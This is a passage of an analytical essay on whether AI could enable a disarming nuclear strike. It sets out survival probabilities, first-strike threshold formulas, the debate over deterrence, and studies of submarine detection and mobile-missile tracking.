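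Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival keeps 300 nuclear weapons in separate places and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, three weapons survive. If the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. For a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs about a 99.98 percent chance against each weapon, or one failure in nearly 6,000 attempts.

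| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average survivors out of 300 | Chance that none survives | Chance that none survives, given a 5% risk of one error that spoils the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 70% |
| 99.98% | 0.06 | 94% | 89% |
| 99.999% | 0.003 | 99.7% | 94.7% |

The chance of destroying an entire arsenal depends on the number of separate targets, not the number of warheads. Ten submarines at sea are ten targets, and a 99 percent chance of sinking each one gives a 90 percent chance of sinking them all. But missing a submarine is much worse than missing a missile truck. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one escaped, the attacker probably wouldn't win in any meaningful sense.

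On paper, an attacker can reach a probability of 0.9998 with ordinary weapons by firing more of them at each target. If one warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, two have a 99 percent chance and four have a 99.99 percent chance. An attacker with 1,200 such warheads would then have a 97 percent chance of destroying all 300 targets. These figures hold only if whatever makes one warhead miss doesn't also make the others miss.

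### Errors that affect every shot

Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, examined this problem for a Soviet strike on the 1,000 silos that then held America's Minuteman missiles. They started with the kind of estimate that was alarming Washington, which assumed that every Soviet missile would work. On that assumption, one accurate warhead had a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo and two had an 86 percent chance, so 2,000 warheads might destroy nearly nine-tenths of the force. With a more plausible reliability of 75 percent, the figure for two warheads fell to 72 percent.

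Bunn and Tsipis then separated random errors from shared ones. If an error varies at random from one warhead to the next, an attack with 2,000 warheads amounts to 2,000 independent trials, and the number of silos destroyed will be close to the average. If every warhead has the same error, the attack is a single trial, and its result could be far from the average. A map might place a whole missile field slightly too far south, for example, or the prevailing wind might push every warhead the same way. Small shared errors would not have spoiled the attack, because a half-megaton warhead could destroy a silo from 300 metres away. Larger ones could have, and nobody could rule them out. Warheads might also destroy one another, since the first explosion at a silo produces radiation, wind and debris that can wreck the next warhead to arrive. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not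 be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the silos.

When weapons are hidden, the worst shared errors are more likely to come from finding them than from hitting them. If there is a 5 percent chance that one type of decoy fools every sensor the attacker has, the chance of total success cannot exceed 95 percent, however accurate each shot is. An attacker that wants a 95 percent chance overall would then have to be certain that nothing else will cause a miss.

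Adding sensors doesn't prevent a mistake that enters after the attacker has combined the sensor data. On 9 November 1979, the American early-warning system showed operators 250 incoming Soviet missiles, and then 2,200, because someone had left a training tape in place. Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT explain in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* that the tape also simulated the information that would have confirmed the launches.

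People who quote the 5 percent figure tend to overlook that shared errors can also make total success more likely. If the chance of destroying each weapon is still 99 percent, but everything depends on one AI system that locates either all 300 weapons or none of them, there is a 99 percent chance that no weapons survive and a 1 percent chance that they all do. Someone who expects a breakthrough in sensing can reasonably argue that it would work this way. Multiplying 0.99 by itself 300 times is then the wrong calculation, and the attacker has to know whether its system works.

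### What an attacker could test

Attackers can test the parts of a strike. According to Bunn and Tsipis, the United States typically flew a new missile 25 to 30 times when first deploying it, then five to ten times a year. Crews fired from California at Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, rather than over the Arctic at the Soviet Union. Engineers also tested components on the ground, but could not reproduce a warhead's return through the atmosphere there.

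Even a perfect record in a small number of tests proves little. As a rule of thumb, an attacker that has run n tests without a failure can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below 3/n. Thirty test flights without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent. To establish the one-in-6,000 rate from tests alone, the attacker would need more than 17,000 successful tests in a row.

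An attacker could learn much more about its tracking system than about its missiles, because it could run the system every day. If the system predicted which tunnel a launcher would come out of, or when a submarine would return to port, analysts could check. A year of correct predictions might well impress a sceptical general. But these checks cover only weapons that the attacker knows about. A launcher that has sat in a cave for three years, and isn't on the attacker's list, generates no wrong predictions. The rival may also be saving decoys, routes and radio procedures for a war, and the attacker would learn little about these from a year of watching peacetime routine.

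An attacker can't rehearse the whole operation against the real target. It would need about 59 flawless rehearsals to be 95 percent confident that the risk of a shared error was below 5 percent. It could use simulations instead, and very capable AI would improve them. An AI system might also identify possible deceptions that human planners had missed, but the attacker would still have to guess which of them the rival had prepared.

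### The first-strike threshold

How much would a government have to gain before it accepted these risks? Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula. The paper is mainly about the race to build AGI, and Tan uses a nuclear standoff as a comparison. A first strike is exactly as good as waiting when

pV − (1 − p)D − I = 0,

which rearranges to

V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p.

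- V is the value to the attacker of disarming its rival. The formula gives the lowest V at which a strike is worthwhile.
- p is the probability that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate. (In the brinkmanship formula, p was the chance of disaster.)
- D is what the attacker loses if the strike fails and the rival retaliates.
- I is the cost of the strike itself, which the attacker pays whether or not it succeeds.

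If I is zero, this is Powell's limit on acceptable risk in a different form, because in both cases a government weighs a possible gain against a chance of ruin.

Suppose an attacker would lose 1,000 units of value from nuclear retaliation and 10 from the strike itself. With a 95 percent chance of success, the prize must be worth at least (10 + 50) / 0.95, or about 63, to justify the strike. With a 50 percent chance, it must be worth at least (10 + 500) / 0.5 = 1,020, slightly more than the loss from retaliation. An attacker with a 99 percent chance against each of 300 independent targets has only a 5 percent chance of destroying them all, so the prize must be worth at least 19,200.

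Doubts about the intelligence raise the threshold quickly. If advisers tell a president that the strike has a 99 percent chance of working, the threshold is about 20. Suppose the president thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the rival has fooled the AI system behind that estimate, in which case the strike will fail. The overall chance of success then falls to 79 percent, and the threshold rises to about 275. Evidence that the system could be trusted would lower the threshold a great deal, whereas locating a few more launchers would hardly change it.

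Tan sets the value of waiting at about zero, on the reasoning that a state that waits survives and keeps what it has. Frightened governments don't see it that way. If a government expects waiting to cost it L, then a strike only has to be better than −L:

V = (I + (1 − p)D − L) / p.

The threshold has fallen by L/p. With p at 0.95 and L at 60, it falls by 63, to zero, so the government would strike even if victory gained it nothing except relief from the danger. An L of 60 is a small fear on this scale. A government should feel that much if it sees a 6 percent chance of a nuclear attack that would mean a loss of 1,000. With p at 0.5, the same fear lowers the threshold only from 1,020 to 900. Fear is therefore most dangerous when a government already thinks its strike would probably work.

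In one special case, the prospect of nuclear destruction stops restraining a government. This happens when the government thinks waiting is as likely to bring an equally destructive attack as striking is to bring retaliation. The two expected losses cancel, D drops out of the formula, and the threshold is just I/p. Tan finds this cancellation in the AGI race, where an AI that escaped control would ruin both the state that deployed it and the state that waited. A nuclear standoff is safer than that race only as long as waiting is safer than attacking.

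The state behind in AI has more to fear but much less reason to strike. If its own attack had a 5 percent chance of success, it would need to expect to lose 960 by waiting, nearly as much as in a nuclear war, before its threshold fell to zero. It would do better to hide its weapons or give more commanders the authority to launch them, as Goldstein and Salib expect. The leading state might interpret those steps as preparations to attack, which would raise its own L.

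Leaders may be more cautious than the formula implies. It averages good and bad outcomes, but Bunn and Tsipis argue that anyone planning such an attack will also consider the worst plausible outcome and refuse to gamble without extremely high confidence. The formula also uses a single figure for failure, whether one warhead survives or 300, and strategists have argued for sixty years about whether those outcomes are equally bad.

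### Do a few surviving warheads deter as well as many?

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), Pimpale defines a successful strike as one that destroys almost all of a rival's weapons, so that the rival cannot launch "a sufficiently deterring second strike". Whether a strike meets this definition depends on how many surviving warheads would be enough to deter the attacker.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought the threat of one bomb was probably enough to deter an attack. In 1969 he accused think-tank analysts of living in an unreal world when they treated the loss of dozens of cities as something a sane leader might choose. He wrote that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one city would be a catastrophic blunder, and that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013)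 quotes the rule of Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, though it took 95 percent to reassure the Europeans.

The best argument for this school is that almost nothing a government could win by attacking is worth losing a city. Glaser and Fetter (2016) apply it to a 1968 official American document that claimed the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent" if the United States could cut its own deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. They ask what an American president would do at the risk of 10 million lives that he wouldn't do at the risk of 120 million, and it's hard to think of anything. Craig and Amadae (2021), in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, point to the concessions the United States made over Berlin and Cuba despite its larger arsenal. They also recall Harold Macmillan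 telling Eisenhower in 1959 that eight bombs would finish Britain. Even a very successful disarming strike might not save a small country from being destroyed by the few bombs that survived.

Supporters of damage limitation, the policy of reducing the harm an opponent's weapons could do even if some would get through, instead imagine a president who is already in a severe crisis and believes the enemy may be about to attack. With peace no longer an option, the president can wait and perhaps suffer the enemy's full force, or strike first and certainly suffer whatever is left of it. If waiting might mean losing twenty cities and striking means losing two, the difference is tens of millions of lives, which matters even though both outcomes are terrible.

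The same difference could make threats more credible before any war began. Few people doubt that the United States would retaliate for an attack on Chicago, but one can reasonably doubt that it would risk losing Chicago to defend Tokyo. By Kroenig's reasoning, a president who expected to lose two cities instead of twenty could more believably threaten to escalate on Japan's behalf.

How much more believable a government's threats become when it expects to lose fewer cities depends on how much of the harm comes from the first few. Suppose losing twenty cities does 1,000 units of harm and the prize in dispute is worth 10. Under the brinkmanship formula, the government will accept a 1 percent risk of war. If every city counts equally, losing two does 100 units of harm, and the acceptable risk rises to 9 percent. If the first two account for most of the harm, because losing them sets off a financial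 collapse or ends the government's control of the country, that loss might do 600 units of harm, and the acceptable risk rises only to 1.6 percent. The damage-limitation school's argument requires harm to be spread somewhat evenly across the cities, while Bundy's side needs something like the pattern in which the first few losses do most of the harm.

Researchers can investigate part of this by estimating how many warheads would survive and what each would destroy. Glaser and Fetter calculate that ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of America's ten largest cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's output. That favours the second pattern. Earlier official estimates greatly understated such damage because they left out fire. In the 1960s American planners thought it would take 200 one-megaton warheads to kill a fifth to a quarter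 of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Later studies that included fire found that 70 could kill a fifth of the Soviet population, and 40 could kill a fifth of the American population.

It is also an empirical question whether leaders who expect fewer losses take more risks, but the evidence is the same short list of crises that Kroenig and his critics argued over. Other parts of the dispute are value judgements, such as how bad losing two cities would be compared with losing an ally. Planners based even the scientific-looking 1960s standard for assured destruction on the point beyond which more warheads would add little damage, rather than on evidence of what Soviet leaders would find unbearable.

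Glaser and Fetter accept the logic of damage limitation but advise the United States against pursuing it toward China. They think the benefits are small and that the effort would make war more likely, partly because China would feel pressure to launch early in a crisis. Their distinction between breaking a peace and striking when war seems inevitable also bears on AI. By Bundy's reasoning, a few surviving weapons should deter a government from giving up peace to rule its rival, but they might not be enough if that government became convinced that war was coming anyway.

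### Models of attacks on real arsenals

Since early in the Cold War, analysts have been estimating how many weapons would survive a disarming strike. Leitenberg (2026), a historical study of American counterforce, surveys more than 40 models of a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. By the mid-1960s, according to Lieber and Press (2016), neither superpower could have disarmed the other, because there were too many targets and missile guidance was too poor.

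In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) based their claim of American nuclear primacy on a simple model of a nuclear exchange, in which a first strike could conceivably destroy all of Russia's and China's long-range nuclear weapons. Their result for Russia depended on surprise, and they expected an attack on an alerted Russian force to fail. *Open to question* (2006) disputed the model's inputs. It argued that even if Russia ended the decade with as few as 150 land-based missiles, about half would be on mobile launchers, which would have a good chance of surviving if crews operated them properly. Lieber and Press had discounted the launchers because they rarely patrolled, but outsiders knew very little about how often they did.

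China is a harder case for the view that deterrence requires certainty. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled a Soviet strike on China in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" each time, yet nobody attacked. In an earlier article on uncertainty, Wu argues that China relied on making its adversaries doubt that a strike would succeed completely, and that they came to see it as able to retaliate once it had mobile, concealable missiles that could reach them. He also criticises Lieber and Press for assuming that American intelligence was perfect.

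In 2016 China had about 20 silo-based missiles and 25 mobile ones that could reach American cities. Glaser and Fetter estimate that if the United States knew where all the silos were, ten submarine-launched missiles would have a 55 to 95 percent chance of destroying every silo-based missile. They expect roughly all 25 mobile missiles to survive and 20 of those to launch successfully. If the United States fired two interceptors at each incoming warhead, about ten would get through. Most of the 20 would get through if China also used decoys and attacked the radars.

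That result assumes that China sends its launchers out early in the crisis, keeps them hidden and can still give the order to fire after an attack on its command system. It also assumes that the launchers can fire from places China hasn't prepared in advance. Glaser and Fetter think they very likely can, but Wu wrote in 2013 that Chinese crews could launch only from sites they had already surveyed. If Wu was right, an attacker could bomb those sites instead of hunting for the launchers.

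RAND estimates that Glaser and Fetter cite show how much the alert level matters:

| State of Chinese forces | Warheads surviving in 2003 | Warheads surviving in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Low alert | 6 | 15–27 |
| High alert | 15 | 41–72 |

Going on alert multiplied the number of surviving weapons by about 2.5, roughly the same as the low estimate of China's gain from fourteen years of building up its arsenal. An attacker would therefore want to strike before the alert, when there might be no crisis to justify an attack.

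Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos, running each type of attack 10,000 times. They assumed that every Russian missile worked perfectly and that no warhead interfered with another. An attack with one warhead per silo left about 205 American missiles. An attack with every ballistic missile Russia had deployed, which meant three or four warheads per silo, left about 102. If each additional warhead had been as effective as the first, only about 40 would have survived. The additional warheads were probably less accurate, since an attacker uses its best weapons first. The simulation leaves out American submarines.

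Smaller arsenals could still be hard to destroy. The Russian International Affairs Council modelled American and Russian forces cut to 1,000 warheads and expected around 250 to survive a first strike.

The published work on China describes a much smaller force than China has now. Wu (2019) thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent back below its 2010 level, and that was before China built about 350 new silos. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take about 700, more than half of the roughly 1,370 that the United States has deployed on missiles. It would need more for China's mobile launchers and submarines, and enough in reserve to deter Russia. If it tried to disarm Russia too, with an independent 95 percent chance of success against each country, its chance of disarming both would be about 90 percent.

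## Could AI find hidden submarines and mobile missiles?

States protect nuclear weapons by sheltering or hiding them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is weakening both methods. Their evidence on shelter is strong. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center summary of the article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017.

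Better guidance made most of the difference. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the typical miss has the same effect as making the warhead eight times more powerful. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, adds that accuracy has greatly reduced the danger of arriving warheads destroying one another, a danger that used to limit attackers to two warheads per silo. If each warhead had a 90 percent chance of success and failures were independent, three warheads per silo would have about a 70 percent chance of destroying all of China's roughly 350 new silos. The attack would use 1,050 of the roughly 1,370 warheads that the United States has on missiles, and an error shared by many warheads could still make it fail.

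Silos now protect a nuclear force mainly by making an attacker use up warheads on them. A state that can't afford hundreds of silos has to rely on hiding its weapons.

### Detecting, identifying, tracking and striking

To destroy a hidden weapon, an attacker must detect that something is there, identify what it is, track it until the attack begins and hit it before it gets away. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. Analysts might spot a truck in a satellite photograph but not know whether it carries a missile, or they might identify a launcher but lose track of it when it drives into a forest.

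AI helps most clearly with identification. Satellites, drones and microphones collect far more data than people can look through, and software trained on earlier examples can pick out the likely launchers. Press argues that machine learning is essentially a way of finding subtle patterns in noise, and that it will get better at this as data and processors improve. AI can also help detect weaker signals, but only if a sensor has recorded them. It can help track launchers by matching today's sightings to yesterday's and guessing where a launcher will go next, but it can't observe a road that no sensor covers. During a strike, it could assign missiles to new targets faster than a human staff could, but it would not shorten the missiles' flight time.

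Rare targets are hard to identify because even an accurate system can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose 10 missile launchers are on the roads among 100,000 vehicles, and an AI system flags 99 percent of the launchers and 1 percent of the other vehicles. It will flag about 10 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, so only about 1 alarm in 100 will be real.

Looking again helps enormously if the errors in each look are independent:

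| Number of looks, all of which must raise an alarm | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 0.1 | 99% |

After three looks, almost every vehicle still on the list is a launcher, but there is about a one-in-four chance that the system has dropped at least one launcher. If the attacker instead kept every vehicle that raised an alarm in at least two of the three looks, it would have a 99.7 percent chance of keeping all ten launchers. The list would also include about 30 ordinary vehicles, but the attacker could aim at all 40.

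False alarms alone therefore don't protect the launchers for long, but errors that recur across sensors and repeated looks protect them better. A decoy that fools every sensor will still be on the list of suspected launchers after thirty looks, and the sensors will miss a launcher in a tunnel every time. The attacker also has to know that the truck it saw at noon is the same one it saw at nine, which usually requires tracking it in between.

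### Listening for submarines

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater but sound can travel a long way, so navies hunt submarines mainly with sonar. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones on a hull, on the seabed or on a cable behind a ship to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. The submarine's crew can't tell that anyone is listening. The listener learns the direction of the sound but often little about its distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, which works even against a very quiet submarine. However, the crew can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo, which gives the crew a chance to avoid the hunter.

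Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear submarines have become so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009. The sea is also noisy, and in the deep central part of the South China Sea, the background noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near the island of Hainan, where China bases submarines, a small change in direction can make the same sound arrive a hundred or even a thousand times weaker.

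Climate change will also alter these conditions, as *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) explains. Warmer surface water bends sound down into cooler layers. NATO scientists modelled the effect and found that it could sharply shorten sonar ranges in the North Atlantic and western Pacific, according to *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* (Environmental Health News).

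A sonar system has to classify faint sounds as submarines or something else, thousands or even millions of times an hour. If its operators make it more sensitive, it misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. AI can improve this trade-off but can't remove it.

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies most often expected to expose submarines and found that only one, AI applied to passive sonar, would improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. The finding about AI rests on openly published research, and a navy that had made a breakthrough would probably keep it secret. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, interprets the open research in much the same way. Neural networks work best when combined with knowledge of ocean physics,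 and they still perform worse as the signal gets fainter.

Both forecasts also treat AI mainly as a better way to process signals, whereas in Pruet and colleagues' thought experiment it speeds up the invention of sensors.

### Searching an ocean

A worked example from Stefanick illustrates how much detection would have to improve. Five missile submarines patrol separate areas that together cover 3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of the waters where either Russia or China probably keeps its submarines. Ten American attack submarines hunt them, two in each area. Each hunter moves at 10 km/h and detects every submarine within 10 kilometres, with no false alarms, so it sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour.

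If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find all of them in 63 days. But the targets move, and one may wander into water that a hunter has just searched. The chance of having found a given submarine after t days is then

P = 1 − e^(−t/T),

where T is the 63 days that a complete sweep takes. After 60 days, the hunters have about a 60 percent chance of having found any one submarine, but only about a 10 percent chance of having found all five. After 180 days the figures are about 95 and 77 percent.

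A disarming strike would need the positions of all five at nearly the same moment. By the same formula, to have a 95 percent chance of finding them all within one day, the hunters would have to sweep the sea nearly 290 times faster. If AI doubled the range of every sonar, they would sweep it twice as fast. That would be valuable to a navy, but a disarming strike would still require a search more than 100 times faster.

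The hunters could skip the search by following each submarine from port, as American crews often did with Soviet submarines during the Cold War. Those crews could do it because their boats were much quieter, an advantage that Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain over Russia or China. A follower that relies on passive sonar has to manoeuvre to work out its target's distance, and it may not be able to go fast enough without making noise. Following five submarines for months would also occupy a large part of the American attack submarine fleet, which had only 50 boats in 2022.

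Attaching a beacon to the hull would be simpler still, but the submarine's own side could detect any signal strong enough to reach the hunters.

The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* raises the possibility that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of drones to find and stalk missile submarines. Stefanick estimates what this would take in the open ocean. A drone would have to hand the chase over to another before its power ran out, and it could signal over perhaps 10 kilometres. Nobody would know in advance where the handover would happen, so about 100,000 drones would have to wait at 10-kilometre intervals across 10 million square kilometres of sea. More would be under repair or on their way. Longer-lasting batteries wouldn't reduce the number on station, because the signalling range determines how closely the drones must be spaced.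 Stefanick calls the idea impractical, although cheap mass production could make 100,000 drones seem less absurd than it does now.

### Magnets, lasers and wakes

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an instrument can detect the distortion from about a kilometre away. Some people claim that quantum sensors, which use the behaviour of atoms to measure very weak fields, could extend this to 6 kilometres. The distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so at 6 kilometres it is 216 times weaker than at one. Stefanick notes that an instrument sensitive enough to detect this would also be very easy to fool with a magnetic decoy. Sanchez concludes that quantum sensors don't address the factors that limit submarine detection.

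Lasers can penetrate some way into clear water, and Chinese scientists have proposed a satellite that would use one to study the upper ocean. Stefanick estimates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine with a few of them, which would take a laser of about 2 kilowatts. For comparison, laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. The beam could not get through dense cloud, and clouds cover between half and four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait. Any other object ten metres across would cause a false alarm.

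Radar satellites can't detect a deep submarine directly but might detect the pattern its wake makes on the surface. American and Soviet scientists worked hard on this method from the 1970s. It can work when a submarine is moving fast at shallow depth and the wind is light. Missile submarines on patrol move slowly and stay deep, and Stefanick has found no evidence that radar can reliably track them across an ocean.

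Other researchers expect these obstacles to be overcome. *Transparent Oceans*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, concluded that keeping missile submarines hidden may become impossible by the 2050s. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, considers whether non-acoustic detection, drones and advanced computing could together end the long stalemate between submarines and their hunters. Combining methods is better than relying on one, since a quiet submarine may still have a detectable magnetic field. But most non-acoustic methods work only at short range or in good conditions, so a hunter would first need to know roughly where to look.

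The disagreement is partly about dates. Stefanick's forecast covers "the next 20 years and beyond", and someone could accept it for the 2030s while doubting that the new Columbia-class submarines will stay safe throughout their service lives.

### Home waters and the open ocean

Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, mainly because American submarines can sail straight into tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. In an area ten times larger than the one in the worked example, the same ten hunters would need about five years to have a 95 percent chance of finding any one submarine, even if American submarines were no quieter than Russian or Chinese ones.

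Russia and China keep their submarines closer to home, in protected waters known as bastions. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and nearby waters. A bastion is a smaller place to search but a much more dangerous one. The defender can lay microphones and mines on the seabed, connect them to the shore by cable and patrol overhead with aircraft. It can also use active sonar freely because it doesn't need to stay quiet. A hunter does, and it also has to carry everything it needs across an ocean.

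Searching also exposes the hunter. Suppose that in any given hour the defender is three times as likely to find the hunter as the hunter is to find a missile submarine. The defender will then make the first find three times out of four. More seabed sensors improve the defender's odds. Even a hunter that finds a missile submarine can lose its advantage, since the submarine can lead it within range of friendly sensors. Cold War analysts called this "delousing".

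AI adds to the defender's advantage in one respect. Machine learning needs examples, and a navy with fixed sensors in its own waters can collect them all year round and reliably record which ships and submarines were there. An intruder has far fewer chances to collect such data.

China's "Transparent Ocean" programme seems to fit this pattern. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a network of sensors in five layers, from the seabed to space, that China is building across the western Pacific. In an exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time. Horowitz (2026), a former Pentagon official who testified to a congressional commission about China's undersea plans, was worried mainly about the risk to American attack submarines, which would be important in a war over Taiwan.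 He also warned that public information about the programme is limited. A network in those waters would make it harder for American crews to hunt China's missile submarines. It would do much less to find American missile submarines elsewhere in the Pacific, unless China extended it much farther.

Submarines are more exposed when they leave protected waters. To get from the East China Sea to the open Pacific, a Chinese submarine would probably pass through the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide. Stefanick quotes estimates by Chinese naval researchers that a large American seabed array there could detect a slow submarine from somewhere between 5 and 63 kilometres away. Such a wide range suggests that both sides would find it hard to know whether a particular submarine had got through undetected. China's longer-range JL-3 missile reduces the need for its submarines to make the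 passage.

This reassurance is weaker for small fleets. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol at a time, so a hunter would have to find only one submarine rather than five on the same day.

### How quickly a launcher gets lost

A mobile launcher is easier to spot than a submarine, but it can disappear in minutes. At 40 km/h it can travel 10 kilometres in a quarter of an hour, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Doubling the time doubles the radius, which quadruples the area.

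Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, gives a way to turn this area into a number of warheads. China then had an average of 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre, and a 100-kiloton warhead could destroy a launcher within about 2.9 kilometres, so each warhead covered nearly 6 kilometres of road. Applied to a launcher moving at 40 km/h, the method gives these results:

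| Time from last sighting to the warheads' arrival | Possible area (sq km) | Road in that area (km) | Warheads needed for one launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 314 | 53 | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 | 214 | 37 |
| 1 hour | 5,030 | 855 | 149 |
| 2 hours | 20,100 | 3,420 | 594 |

The table overstates the attacker's problem where roads wind or a river blocks the way. It understates the problem where roads are dense, because the attacker then has to cover the whole area and needs about twice as many warheads. If a poor road limits the launcher to 20 km/h, the attacker needs only a quarter as many warheads.

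In Li's calculation, the survival of China's mobile launchers depends much less on outrunning a missile than on moving out of sight before it is fired. Li took 14 minutes as the flight time of a missile fired from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away. If the United States knew where all the launchers were when it fired, it would need 8 to 16 warheads for each one, even if they drove away at 40 km/h. Li assumed that China would have about 20 launchers, so a few hundred warheads would be enough to destroy them all. But if the last sighting was an hour old when the missile took off, the United States would need more than 200 warheads for each launcher.

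### Tracking launchers from space

Most studies of mobile missiles concentrate on radar because it can detect a launcher at night or through heavy cloud, when a satellite's camera can't. A radar satellite has two main modes. Imaging mode combines echoes from many points along the satellite's orbit into a detailed picture, which works well for stationary objects. Moving-target mode detects the small change in frequency when a radar wave bounces off something moving towards or away from the satellite. It doesn't detect a launcher that stops or drives across the beam instead of along it.

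Roadside objects can also block the beam. Li calculates that three-storey buildings beside a road would hide a launcher from a passing satellite about three-quarters of the time. Hills with 45-degree slopes would hide it nearly as often, and tall trees on both sides would hide it almost completely. Chinese crews would know roughly when each satellite was due and could choose their route and what weather to travel in.

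Gaps in coverage make this much worse for the attacker. According to an example research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), a gap of tens of minutes lets a launcher move tens of kilometres without risk of detection. If the crew moves only during the gaps and hides in between, the attacker loses the launcher and may not find it again. The attacker also has to track the whole force continuously, at night and in storms, for days or even weeks until it decides to strike.

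In 2000 the US Congress ended a plan for 24 radar satellites that officials had expected to cost less than $10 billion over 20 years. A later plan had 21. MacDonald (2021), in a doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated radar constellations and attacks on mobile missiles and found that an attacker would need at least 50 satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that cheap countermeasures, including some that states already had, could defeat the system. The Stanton proposal names jammers and simple physical decoys as likely countermeasures.

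The price is probably the finding least likely to hold up. A few hundred billion dollars for 50 satellites is several billion each, and satellites have since become much cheaper to build and launch. The Finnish company ICEYE alone has launched more than 50 small radar satellites. That doesn't mean it has passed MacDonald's threshold, because its satellites are built mainly to take pictures of chosen places, not to follow moving vehicles across a continent. But as satellites get cheaper, the cost of tracking mobile missiles does less to protect them.

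The argument from countermeasures should last longer. A later paper, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023), considers several kinds of sensor working together, not just radar. MacDonald argues that earlier writers tacitly assumed crews would operate their launchers badly. He finds that states can easily make mobile missiles survivable today with simple changes in how crews operate, and that technical countermeasures could keep them survivable into the near future. This is reassuring only if crews make those changes, rather than keeping launchers parked in a few known garrisons or always using the same roads.

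In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that the United States could now use better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors for the same task, and could pass what they found to commanders much faster. Townsend (2021), in *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat*, expected that satellites would be able to observe military forces in nearly real time, anywhere and in any conditions. The strategist Paul Bracken thinks that data analysis, computer vision and drones are making the hunt for mobile missiles "faster, cheaper, and better".

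The case that AI could find hidden nuclear forces is strongest when it rests on many different sensors. A launcher that radar can't see might still be picked up by a vibration sensor buried near its base, or appear in a maintenance file that a spy has copied. The defender has to guard against all of these at once, and may not know that some of them exist. This is a weakness in studies that show how to defeat one kind of satellite. It is less clear how much the combination would help an attacker, because the public evidence consists mostly of lists of improving sensors. No state has shown, in the Gulf War or since, that it can track an entire nuclear force inside a large, well-defended country.

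Bracken also suggests in FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that the missiles and the means of finding them evolve together. If so, neither side should expect a lead to last, and a study that compares current satellites with current decoys will soon be out of date.

### AI and deception

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, expects better deception to help deterrence hold. In 2019 he and a colleague, Marjory Blumenthal, suggested that military deception would be AI's "killer app". Software that recognises a launcher in a picture is closely related to software that produces a convincing fake. A defender could test its decoys against its own detection system and adjust them until the system mistook them for real launchers. It could also generate false radio traffic.

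A navy can mislead submarine hunters without AI. Stefanick notes that it can record one of its own submarines and play the sound through an underwater loudspeaker. In shallow water, sound from far away loses the high frequencies that would help a listener tell the recording from a real submarine. A Russian design bureau has advertised an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 kilometres. Because simple methods like these already work, Stefanick expects AI to improve undersea deception but not transform it.

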